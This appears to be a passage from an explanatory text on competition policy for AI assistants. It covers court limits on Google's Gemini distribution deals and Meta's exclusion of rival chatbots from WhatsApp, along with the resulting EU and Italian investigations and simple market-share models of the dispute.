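Courts can restrict defaults without changing the assistant itself. Judge Mehta's 2025 order in the search case also barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini, so a rival can get onto the same phones. But Google may still pay phone makers to include Gemini, and the rival may have to outbid it for the best place.

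### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Messaging apps offer another route to users, and they have strong network effects of their own. People use WhatsApp because their friends and relatives do. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, put its assistant, Meta AI, inside the app, where users can reach it without downloading anything.

Rival assistants had also been available on WhatsApp, through an interface that Meta provides for businesses to message customers. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms to bar firms whose main product was a general assistant from offering it there. An airline, for example, could still use AI to answer questions about its flights. Assistants already on WhatsApp had until January 15, 2026 to leave. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would leave, and said more than 50 million people had used it on WhatsApp.

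Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta in July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It extended the case to the new terms in November, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that excluding rival assistants appeared to break competition law and that it intended to impose temporary measures. In March, Meta offered to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months if they paid a fee. Neither authority had made a final decision by then.

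A fee can keep rivals out almost as well as a ban. Suppose Meta charges a rival assistant 5 cents for each reply, and a user gets ten replies a day. The rival would pay Meta $15 a month for that user, which is more than it could hope to earn from a free user. Meta AI could send the same replies without paying an outside company for access.

Meta argued that general chatbots strained a system it had built for other purposes, and that their makers could reach people through app stores and websites. The second argument is convincing for ChatGPT, because the 50 million people who had tried it on WhatsApp are fewer than 5 percent of the 1.1 billion who used it monthly by May 2026. It is less convincing for small firms, because messaging apps are becoming an important way for personal agents to find users. 赵 reports that one such agent, Instinct, quickly became popular on Apple's iMessage in August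 2026. People can text these agents as they would a human assistant, so a separate app would remove much of the appeal.

The network effect in this dispute comes from messaging rather than Meta AI. If your friends all left WhatsApp, you would open the app less often, and an assistant would no longer gain much from being inside it. Metcalfe's law might describe how WhatsApp's value grows, but *N* would be the number of people who send messages on WhatsApp, whether or not they use Meta AI.

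Suppose the two assistants in the two-firm contest are equally good, but being inside WhatsApp makes one of them worth $1 a month more to each user. If μ, which measures how much tastes differ, is $2, that assistant gets 62 percent of the users. Its share then stays at 62 percent, because its new users don't make it more useful to the next person. If the convenience were worth $4 a month, its share would be 88 percent, which might look like tipping but would be caused by the convenience rather than by users attracting more users.

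The remedy is different too. If Meta gave rival assistants the same access on the same terms, the split would return to 50/50, even if everyone stayed on WhatsApp. Connecting WhatsApp to other messaging services would make it easier to leave, but people who stayed would still have only Meta AI inside it.
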